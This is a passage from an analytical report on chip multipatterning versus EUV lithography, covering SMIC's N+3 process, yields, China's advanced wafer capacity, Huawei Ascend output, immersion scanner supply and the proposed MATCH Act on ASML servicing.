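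One failure in a million is still a lenient limit, since a chip with a billion cuts would have a thousand faults. At one in a billion, the same formula leaves a range of 0.8 nm in the best of the three cases and none in the other two. Mack and Adel also assumed a single EUV exposure for the cuts. Immersion DUV would need several masks, each with its own overlay error.

The next table shows how a fixed error matters more as the pitch shrinks. Semiconductor Engineering gives 30% of the feature size as a typical overlay tolerance, and 2 to 2.5 nm as the overlay that leading customers achieve on real products. The last column applies to two features from different masks, whose independent errors of 2.5 nm each combine to 3.5 nm.

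| Pitch | Line width | Tolerance | Share used by one 2.5 nm error | Share used by two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 nm | 38 nm | 11.4 nm | 22% | 31% |
| 40 nm | 20 nm | 6.0 nm | 42% | 59% |
| 32 nm | 16 nm | 4.8 nm | 52% | 74% |
| 28 nm | 14 nm | 4.2 nm | 60% | 84% |
| 20 nm | 10 nm | 3.0 nm | 83% | 118% |

### Steps, time and cost compared with EUV

Imec (2018) estimated the savings from EUV for wiring at a pitch of 32 nm, which is the clearest comparison for a single dense layer. The table combines those estimates with the process imec described in 2017. The etch counts are minimums, taken from the steps above.

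| | SAQP with immersion blocks | SAQP with an EUV block | Single EUV exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Masks | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Spacer depositions | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Etches to form the lines | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Etches to form the blocks | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All process steps (index) | 100 | about 40 | about 20 |
| Wafer cost (index) | 100 | 80 | about 77 |

The cost figures also assume that EUV prints the vias. Most of the saving comes from using EUV for blocks and vias, and using it for the lines as well adds only about 3%. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker then preparing a 7 nm process, also planned to use EUV for contacts and vias before lines. It expected this first step alone to reduce the mask count of its critical layers by 25%, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017*.

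Imec did not publish the number of steps behind its index, but SemiAnalysis reports that one of Intel's metal layers takes more than 40 process steps, including three EUV exposures and one spacer doubling. An all-immersion SAQP layer has one more exposure and a second doubling, so it probably takes more steps. Much of this work happens outside the scanner. Each cycle includes film deposition, resist coating, baking, cleaning and measurement, according to SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved*. A factory that replaces EUV with multipatterning therefore needs more deposition and etching tools as well as more immersion scanners.

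The extra steps also take time. Imec estimated that simpler patterning could save days or weeks for each batch of wafers. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a chip with about 70 lithography layers takes a little over three months to make, each layer takes about 1.3 days on average. At that rate, three extra exposures add about four days to a layer, and ten such layers add about 40 days.

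This delay also slows yield improvement, because engineers wait longer to learn whether a change has worked. Gary Patton, then chief technology officer of GlobalFoundries, acknowledged this effect in an interview with Cutress (2018), *The Future of Silicon*, but said quadruple patterning had not been a major problem where his company used it. TSMC's success with N7 supports his view, at least for pitches of that generation.

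Some estimates make multipatterning cheaper than EUV. An early one by the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, reported by Siemens, found that a single EUV exposure cost more than any multipatterning scheme it considered. More recently, SemiWiki used cost figures from *EUV Ecosystem Expansion into DRAM Manufacturing* (Snyder, Light and Niroomand, 2021) to argue that two rounds of DUV litho-etch cost much less than one EUV exposure, and that four rounds cost less than two EUV exposures. By SemiWiki's figures, two DUV rounds use half as much energy as one EUV exposure, and four rounds use just under 85% as much.

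The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Imec's 32 nm layer needs SAQP and three block masks, so two DUV rounds are not enough. Imec develops EUV processes with ASML, and it made its estimates before any factory used EUV in volume. In its own 2018 tests, the resist it chose for 32 nm lines needed a dose of 45 millijoules per square centimetre, more than twice the target of 20. A higher dose slows the EUV scanner, which would raise costs.

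Yield probably matters more than cost per exposure when comparing multipatterning with EUV. *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018) compared several processes, assuming no wafers or chips were lost to defects, and found similar costs for immersion and EUV. The comparison favoured EUV once it included yield losses and manufacturing time. Multipatterning can therefore look competitive on cost per wafer even when it costs more per working chip.

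### Where the method stops

Each doubling halves the pitch, so the immersion scanner's limit of 76 nm becomes 38 nm after one doubling, 19 nm after two and 9.5 nm after three. A wiring layer with a 40 nm pitch therefore needs only one doubling (SADP), but a layer with a 35 nm pitch needs two (SAQP). In 2019 imec reported using three doublings to turn a printed pitch of 128 nm into one of 16 nm. That is finer than the 26 nm pitch ordinary EUV scanners are rated for, and the lines had smoother edges than imec's EUV versions. But imec described the process as extremely long and complex, which makes it expensive and hard to control.

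EUV runs into a similar problem at finer pitches. Imec found that single exposures with 0.33-NA scanners reached their practical limit at a pitch of 30 to 32 nm, largely because random failures break some lines and join others. Below that, EUV also needs multipatterning, with the same loss of design freedom. But because EUV starts from a finer pattern, it can get from 32 nm to 16 nm with one doubling, while immersion DUV needs three doublings to get there.

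As features shrink, holes and cuts become impractical sooner than lines. If any two holes on a mask must be at least 110 nm apart, the mask can hold only a limited number per unit of area. Shrinking a via layer by 30% in both directions doubles the density of its holes, which roughly doubles the number of masks needed. In the case that Ai and colleagues simulated, the number rose from four to eight. Each added mask must be written before production can begin, and it brings another exposure, another etch and another chance of misalignment.

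Small losses at each layer compound. If a chipmaker replaces 20 EUV layers with multipatterning, and each replacement spoils an additional 1% of the dies, it keeps 82% of the good dies it would have had with EUV. At 3% per layer it keeps 54%, and the cost per good die nearly doubles even if the wafers cost no more to process. At 10% it keeps only 12%, although the scanner and the spacers can still produce every line.

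## What SMIC's chips show about multipatterning in practice

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has no EUV scanners and makes every fine layer of its chips by multipatterning. By 2022 it was shipping chips made on N+1, its first 7 nm-class process. *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, a report by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, describes an early example, the processor of the MinerVa Bitcoin miner. N+2 followed in 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor, and N+3 in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030. Phones on sale prove that the method works, and laboratories have measured the chips' dimensions, but all public figures for yield (the share of dies that work), cost and volume are estimates or leaks.

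### Inside the Kirin 9030

The detailed measurements of N+3 come from a June 2026 teardown by Ahmad, Wagner and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. They photographed the bare die to identify its blocks, then cut thin slices through the logic and memory, some across the fins and some across the gates, and imaged them with an electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same with the Helio G99, a budget phone processor that TSMC makes on N6, a refinement of N7 with a few EUV layers. They worked from a handful of slices, so the differences between the two chips are more reliable than the absolute sizes.

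| | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 240 nm | 252 nm | 228 nm |
| M0 pitch | about 40 nm | 40 nm | 32.5 nm |
| M1 pitch | 57 nm | 42 nm | 38 nm |
| M2 pitch | about 40 nm | 42 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | 107.7 | about 93 | 113.4 |

(Most of the N+2 column follows from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report, and its density from the change in cell size.)

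With one spacer doubling (SADP), an immersion scanner can reach a pitch of 38 nm. N+3's M0 has a pitch of 32.5 nm, so it needs SAQP. Its signal wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, the kind of unevenness that repeated spacer steps produce. M1 and M2 are consistent with SADP, though M1 is exactly at the 38 nm limit. A cross-section can show whether lines were doubled or quadrupled, but not whether they were made with DUV or EUV, so the case that SMIC used only DUV rests on its lack of EUV scanners.

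The density figures come from a formula, not a count of transistors. The formula gives a weight of 60% to a simple logic gate and 40% to a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. By this measure, N+3 is 5% denser than N6, exactly matching the difference in height between their standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble logic. SMIC made its cells shorter by putting each gate's contact directly above the working part of the transistor, while TSMC puts it to one side in N6. SMIC's fins are also taller and thinner, about 9.5 times as high as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times for N6. Tall fins carry more current but break more easily during manufacture.

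### Why some call it 5 nm and others 7 nm

Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 a third-generation 7 nm process. TechInsights had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier from its own teardown, describing N+3 in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that remains well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. The firm repeated that judgement in *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, for which it reconstructed the full set of masks.

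The "5 nm" label reflects SMIC's goal for N+3 more than the process's measured features. According to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, some people in the industry call N+3 "five-nanometer-like" because SMIC intends it to perform like a 5 nm process. Its tightest metal pitch, 32.5 nm, gives the label some support because it is closer to the 28 nm of TSMC's N5 than to the 40 nm of the 7 nm generation. Huawei's own figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro, about 155 million transistors per square millimetre, would put it ahead of N5, but Huawei evidently calculates density differently. By the formula Ahmad and Wagner use, N5 has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre and N+3 has 18% fewer. They estimate N+3's densest memory cell at 0.026 square micrometres, about the size of N7's and 24% larger than N5's.

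The same pitch led to headlines about SMIC overtaking Intel, whose current laptop processors on 18A have an M0 pitch of 36 nm. Intel can space its wires further apart because it has moved the power supply to the back of the wafer. N+3 still packs 38% fewer transistors into a given area than 18A's dense cells. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* also rejects the idea that the pitch makes N+3 competitive, but calls its density without EUV an indisputable achievement.

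### Speed and energy use

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phone processors of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's current low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, making it more than five times as efficient. Apple has a newer TSMC process and better core designs, so this gap overstates how much efficiency SMIC loses by doing without EUV.

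Apple's M1 from 2020, made on N5, is a closer comparison. At a similar 4.5 watts, its fast core is 57% faster than Huawei's. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mainly because of its design, and its clock speed is about 16% higher. The process probably accounts for more than the 16% higher clock speed, because a core that does more per cycle also switches more transistors, and Apple's does so without using more power.

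Two other findings point to limits in the process. Huawei's middle and small cores could not hold their rated top speeds, which suggests trouble with heat, power or stability. Ahmad and Wagner also found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin, with two fins per transistor, while designers using N6 can choose faster three-fin cells where timing is critical.

### What happened when TSMC and Intel tried it

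TSMC and Intel had already used multipatterning at this scale, with unrestricted access to the best scanners, etchers and measuring tools. TSMC began volume production on N7 in April 2018. It kept the metal pitch at 40 nm, which a single spacer doubling can produce, and its yields were good enough for it to make processors as large as the 826 mm² A100.

Intel's 10 nm process, which has a similar density, was more ambitious because its tightest metal pitch, 36 nm, required SAQP. Intel had planned to start production in 2016, but in April 2018 it was still shipping only small quantities. Brian Krzanich, then its chief executive, told investors that volume production would slip to 2019. He blamed defects caused by multipatterning and said that some features took five or six patterning steps.

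Intel took other risks besides multipatterning in the same process. It introduced cobalt wiring and placed contacts above the working part of the gate, so it is hard to say how much of the three-year delay came from lithography. Intel eventually solved the problems and made chips in large volumes on later versions of the process, the last of which it renamed Intel 7.

N+3 has more in common with Intel's process than with TSMC's. Both N+3 and Intel's process use SAQP for their tightest wires and put contacts above the working part of the gate, but N+3's M0 pitch is finer than anything Intel attempted at 10 nm. SMIC could follow two companies that had shown what was possible, and its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, was a former TSMC research director. But Intel's experience suggests that a process like this can produce a few working chips for years before it yields well.

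### Yield and wafer cost

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and a teardown can't measure them because dies that fail never reach a phone. In 2025, the bank Mizuho estimated SMIC's yield on Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators at about 30%, according to the technology news site Wccftech. A press report copied to the SemiWiki forum also put the expected yield of a coming "5 nm" process at about 30%. A leak claimed 60 to 70% for "5 nm", but a rival leaker dismissed it as invented, according to Wccftech. In March 2026, Reuters reported that analysts still considered SMIC's 7 nm yields weak.

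SMIC's gross margin fell to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025, from 22.6% a year earlier. SMIC mainly blamed the depreciation of new equipment, while the Chinese outlet Sina blamed low 7 nm yields, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). The margin is weak evidence for either explanation because it covers the whole company, including its many older processes.

A yield figure is hard to interpret without the die size. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work. The table applies the simple random-defect model to that assumption and to Mizuho's 30%, taken as the yield of the large die in the Ascend 910C.

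| Die | Area | Yield if 70% of phone dies work | Yield if 30% of 910C dies work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | 78% |
| Ascend 950 compute die | about 400 mm² | 35% | 48% |
| Ascend 910C compute die | about 665 mm² | 18% | 30% |
| Nvidia A100, for comparison | 826 mm² | 12% | 22% |

A yield of 30% on accelerators and one above 70% on phone chips could therefore both be true of the same factory.

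Huawei's designs are indirect evidence that large dies have low yields at SMIC. The 910C joins two dies of about 665 mm², many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei switched to two dies of about 400 mm². At the defect rate behind Epoch AI's assumption, a wafer gives about 50 good dies of the smaller size but only 14 of the larger.

The evidence on cost is even weaker. The report on SemiWiki's forum put SMIC's "5 nm" price 50% above TSMC's, and the leaker quoted by Wccftech said SMIC's costs were 50% higher because of the DUV tools. Both claims may come from the same rumour. If SMIC's wafers cost 50% more and yielded half as many good dies, each good die would cost three times as much. SMIC's prices are also becoming a worse guide to its costs. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC was using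 93.7% of its capacity and raising prices for customers who have few alternatives.

### How many advanced wafers China makes

Estimates of China's advanced chip capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they called conservative. Nikkei Asia's unnamed sources put the whole country's output of advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. The estimates may differ partly because the first counts wafers that installed tools could process, while the second counts wafers that factories finish. If so, the lower figure is the better guide to current supply.

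Reuters reported that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, planned to have a 7 nm line with a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. According to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, and that three plants dedicated to Huawei could together exceed SMIC's existing capacity. Huawei denied planning plants of its own.

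### The Ascend chips that result

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Those totals are a poor measure of SMIC's output, because Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. The year 2026 is a better test. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million units, which the Wall Street Journal also reported as Huawei's own expectation. About 1.07 million are versions of the Ascend 950, whose compute dies SMIC makes on N+3, and the rest are older 910Cs.

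These volumes require few wafers. At the yields in the table, one wafer provides enough good dies for 25 to 35 Ascend 950s, so 1.07 million of them take about 2,600 to 3,500 wafers a month, before any losses in packaging. That is less than a fifth of even Nikkei Asia's figure for national output. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both conclude that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production more than the supply of SMIC's wafers does. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

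Other Chinese designers are short of wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's output as a more immediate constraint than design skill. Both accounts can be right, because officials help decide who gets capacity, and Nikkei Asia's sources say Huawei receives the most. Phone processors also take up much of SMIC's advanced capacity. They are small enough to yield well, so they made better business sense than accelerators when Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025.

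The Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Per square millimetre of compute die, it delivers about 45% of the B200's 8-bit arithmetic. The B200's process belongs to the N5 family, so N+3's lower density explains less than half of that gap. Epoch AI also points to differences in circuit design, clock speed and power. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit operations, partly because it contains far more silicon. Measured in H100 equivalents, Epoch AI puts expected 2026 production at 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. This comparison uses rated speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

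Huawei has brought its Ascend roadmap forward. In September 2026 it scheduled the Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version would arrive three quarters early, but that Huawei admitted it could not meet demand. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3, so the new schedule does not depend on a finer process.

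### Why N+4 and N+5 would be harder

Ahmad and Wagner used their measurements to work out how SMIC could continue without EUV. N+4 and N+5 are their projections, not processes that SMIC has announced.

| | N+3 (measured) | N+4 (projected) | N+5 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
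| Comparable process | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 | Intel 18A, high-performance cells |

N+4 would get most of its gain from shorter cells. N+3 has five M0 tracks between the power rails of each cell, and SMIC could cut them to four. It would also have to halve the gap between the two types of transistor in the cell, as Intel did at Intel 4. Designers would then have less room to connect transistors, and the smaller gap would leave less margin for error.

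SMIC would also have to reduce the pitch of the M2 wires from 40 to about 35 nm to fit the same number across the shorter cell, and that is too fine for SADP. M1 has three wires for every two gates, so a gate pitch of 54 nm would shrink the M1 pitch to 36 nm and probably require SAQP there too. SMIC could instead use one M1 wire per gate, at an easier 54 nm pitch, but designers would lose some of the routing freedom that makes the dense cells usable. Each change is plausible alone, and Intel reached a similar gate pitch without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner expect the changes together to make N+4 slower and more expensive to develop than N+3 was.

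For N+5, SMIC would have to move the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. The wires on the front could then be spaced further apart, as at 18A, with an M0 pitch of about 34 nm. But SMIC would also have to thin the wafer, align new patterns on its back with the transistors on the front, and expose and connect the contacts from behind. Ahmad and Wagner expect this process to cost much more than leading processes of similar density.

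N+4 had not appeared in Huawei's phones by the autumn of 2026. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reported that Huawei claimed a 55% rise in density for its new phone processor on the same process node, from stacking two dies. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reported that one analyst used photographs of the dies to identify the logic die as N+3 and the memory die as the older N+2. Epoch AI expects N+4 to reach Huawei's accelerators with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, and expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

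## Who can supply the immersion scanners that multipatterning needs

Chipmakers that use multipatterning instead of EUV still need ASML's immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts ASML's share of the immersion market at an estimated 98.7% and says the company delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Every advanced chip that China now makes depends on ASML scanners.

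That supply of 130 machines would also limit chipmakers outside China. Matching one EUV scanner on fine layers takes two or three immersion scanners, so replacing the 80 EUV scanners that ASML can make in 2027 would take about 160 to 220 extra immersion scanners. That is more than ASML delivers in a year, and chipmakers already need its usual output for other layers.

### Why Nikon is rarely the alternative

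Nikon of Japan also sells immersion scanners, but given ASML's market share, it can sell only a handful a year at most. Their specifications are not the main reason for the low sales. The NSR-S636E, which Nikon launched in 2024, has the same wavelength and numerical aperture as ASML's machines. Nikon rates it at 280 wafers per hour with an overlay of 2.1 nm, while ASML's NXT:1980Fi offers 330 wafers per hour and 2.5 nm.

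Mixing scanners from different makers is difficult because every lens distorts the image slightly, and each maker's lenses do so differently. A chipmaker tunes its masks, resists and alignment marks to the scanners it already owns, which are nearly always ASML's. If it prints one critical layer on a Nikon machine, that layer must align to within 2 or 3 nm with layers printed on ASML machines, so engineers must correct for both sets of distortions and qualify the process again. Few chipmakers will risk yield on their densest layers for a somewhat cheaper tool. Nikon said in 2025 that it was developing a new immersion platform, due in its 2028 fiscal year, that would work in factories set up for ASML's scanners.

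For China, Nikon offers no way around export controls, because Japan also restricts sales of advanced chipmaking tools.

### China's own immersion machine

In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners and planned to produce about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. A Reuters source identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders, registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and no website. It has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the state scanner maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier.

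Tom's Hardware reports that SMEE's most advanced shipping product is a dry scanner for 90 nm-class chips, and that no factory ever deployed the 28 nm-class immersion machine SMEE announced in 2023. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a 248 nm scanner with a specified overlay of 15 nm, six times that of ASML's NXT:1980Fi. Yuliangsheng got further with immersion. By September 2025 SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's prototype, which the Financial Times compared to a scanner that ASML brought out in 2008.

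Aishengna's machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm, and in theory 5 nm, with multipatterning. The first units are for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which will use them to validate the machine rather than to add output. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. A day earlier, Reuters had reported that deliveries were expected later in the year.

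As of that summer, neither Aishengna nor the chipmakers had confirmed the programme, and nobody had published the machine's throughput or overlay. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and remained far from matching ASML's models. JP Morgan analysts said that a handful of machines is no evidence of good yield, overlay and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Forecasters expect large-scale use of Chinese immersion tools in the mid-2030s.

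Aishengna still imports many critical components from Japanese suppliers, whose delays limited its 2026 target to about five machines. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the resist for immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). New export controls could therefore hold back the Chinese scanner as well as imported ones. Aishengna should still have buyers, because China has required chipmakers since the end of 2025 to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

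### Turning scanners into wafers

A short formula shows how much capacity 20 machines could provide:

wafers per month = machines × throughput × hours per month × uptime / immersion exposures per wafer

The ASML-class case below assumes 330 wafers per hour, 730 hours in a month and 90% uptime, with all 20 machines installed and always supplied with wafers. The number of immersion exposures per wafer is less certain. A process like SMIC's N+3 probably needs about 40, based on Silicon Matter's estimate that EUV replaced 30 to 40 DUV exposures in TSMC's N5. N+3 is slightly coarser than N5 but also needs immersion for some of its middle wiring. The last column uses 60 in case 40 is too low.

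| Case for 20 machines | Wafers per hour | Uptime | Wafers per month at 40 exposures | At 60 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML-class | 330 | 90% | 108,000 | 72,000 |
| Half the throughput | 165 | 90% | 54,000 | 36,000 |
| Half the throughput and half the uptime | 165 | 45% | 27,000 | 18,000 |

Half of ASML's throughput is a plausible target for the Chinese machine, since ASML's 2007 model processed 131 wafers per hour. All the results are upper limits, because scanners in real factories lose time waiting for wafers, running test batches and repeating failed exposures. Patel discounts EUV tools to about a third of their rated throughput, which would cut the first result from 108,000 to 36,000 if applied here.

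Even so, the lowest results are close to China's entire advanced output, which Nikkei Asia puts at less than 20,000 wafers a month. If Aishengna delivers 20 working machines, their number and speed may not be what limits China's advanced output.

The formula leaves out overlay, which could matter far more. At the usual tolerance of 30% of the feature size, the tightest wires of N+3 allow an error of about 5 nm. A machine with an overlay of 5 nm would use up the whole allowance in a single exposure, so it could process every wafer in the table and still produce few good chips. But wires at a pitch of 80 nm tolerate an error of about 12 nm, so chipmakers could print those with a Chinese scanner and free an ASML scanner for the finest layers. The Chinese scanner could add some advanced capacity this way years before it matched ASML's machines.

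### The ASML machines already in China

For now, China depends on the scanners it has already bought. Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) cites an estimate from the consultancy CTS that Chinese chip plants hold 343 ASML immersion machines. These serve memory plants and older processes as well as SMIC's advanced lines. At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need about 17 years to replace them all. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and the flash maker YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take time to affect them.

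Dutch rules restrict exports of some immersion scanners, but ASML is still allowed to service its machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips. American toolmakers are not allowed to service theirs, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. A bill before the US Congress would close this gap.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days after it became law to adopt two kinds of control. One would cover exports of listed equipment to anywhere in China. The other would require licences for selling to listed plants or servicing machines there, with a policy of refusing them. US officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If a country failed to act, the United States would impose the controls on that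 country's equipment itself, claiming the right to do so because the machines contain American parts or depend on American technology. The law would expire after five years.

That is the bill as introduced in April 2026. Its sponsor soon offered a milder version, which Freifeld of Reuters reported that month kept the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners and the need for servicing licences, but dropped the policy of refusing them. Under that version, Washington could decide how much servicing to allow. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Some observers quoted by Faisal think Washington would grant licences even under the act, since a large loss of Chinese chip output could raise prices worldwide. His November report nevertheless describes the possible servicing rule as a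 policy of denial, and it is unclear which wording would become law.

By early December 2026 the bill had not passed, but congressional negotiators hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before 20 December. The Dutch government was lobbying against it with French support. Prime Minister Rob Jetten, standing beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, called the restrictions "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). A few days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to the same outlet's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

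The main Dutch objection is that each country should set its own export rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government also has a commercial interest. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the act could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15%.

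Supporters reply that the United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, while Dutch and Japanese companies earned money from work that American firms had to give up. The bill could also affect Aishengna. A non-binding passage lists SMEE among the Chinese companies of concern and says that toolmakers in adversary countries should not benefit from American or allied components.

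### Would a servicing ban work?

The case for a ban rests on how much servicing a scanner needs. ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' plants to calibrate the machines and replace worn parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Gigaphoton of Japan make one of those parts, the laser that produces the 193 nm light. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think China's advanced tools would stop working within a year without this support. IO+ reports, without naming a source, that yields would start falling in 12 to 18 months. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that a ban could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

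If a ban cut the fleet's running time by only a tenth, the effect would equal losing 34 ASML scanners. To make up for that, Aishengna would need almost 70 machines at half the throughput, over three times its target for 2027. A gradual loss of alignment accuracy would also damage multipatterned layers.

Opponents doubt that the fleet would decline so fast. Most of the engineers who service it are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors, so chipmakers could hire them after ASML left. Chinese plants already use outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, according to Tom's Hardware. A domestic company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacement lasers. Chipmakers could also strip some scanners for spares, which would shrink the fleet gradually. ChinaTalk therefore expects parts to be a bigger problem than labour, and doubts that the plants would stop suddenly.

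A ban might also help China learn to build scanners. While ASML provides service, a chipmaker that dismantles a working machine risks losing support for the rest of its fleet. A ban would remove that deterrent, so Chinese companies could openly take machines apart, measure the components and share what they found with Aishengna. They would also have to make their own spares, which would give domestic suppliers orders and practice. Dassen argues more broadly that tighter limits would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. The incentive he describes is real, though he is not a neutral source, because ASML stands to lose sales.

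It is less clear how much dismantling scanners would teach China beyond what it could already have learned. Chinese companies have owned immersion scanners for many years, and the country spent $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, so it could afford to sacrifice a few. Engineers can measure the shape of a dismantled lens, but that doesn't show them how to polish and align the next one to the same accuracy. They also can't work out from the parts all the software and calibration methods that keep overlay within 2.5 nm. Chinese engineers would probably learn more from repairing hundreds of machines without ASML's help than from taking a few apart.

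Worn parts could start to reduce output within a year or two, while a domestic industry would need much longer to turn what it learned into scanners that work in volume production. A strictly enforced ban would therefore probably reduce China's advanced chip output in the late 2020s, even if it meant that China stopped needing ASML sooner.

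## How an EUV scanner works and how long it took to create

Air and glass absorb light at 13.5 nm, so an EUV scanner works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs about a third of the light that reaches it. Researchers made the first images this way in the 1980s, but products with EUV-made chips did not go on sale until 2019, mainly because building a bright enough light source took so long.

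### From tin droplet to wafer

*Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes the source that ASML developed with Cymer. Gas pressure forces molten tin through a nozzle, and the jet breaks up into droplets 20 to 30 micrometres across. About 50,000 droplets cross a vacuum chamber each second. A weak laser pre-pulse spreads each one into a wider, thinner target. A carbon dioxide laser with an average power of more than 20 kilowatts then turns the target into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose many of their electrons. *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source* (Mizoguchi, 2025) puts the plasma's temperature at about 300,000 degrees. At that temperature, tin ions emit light at around 13.5 nm.

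The plasma emits light in all directions. A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector, 66 cm across and made by the German optics company Zeiss, gathers part of the light and focuses it through a small opening into the scanner. Hydrogen flows through the chamber to protect the collector from the exploding tin. It slows the fast tin ions and reacts with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that pumps can remove. The hydrogen also absorbs up to 20 or 30% of the EUV light.

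Ordinary mirrors reflect almost no EUV light that hits them head-on, so EUV mirrors are made of dozens of alternating films of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between films reflects a little light, and the films are spaced so that these reflections reinforce one another at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Even the best mirrors reflect less than 70% of the light.

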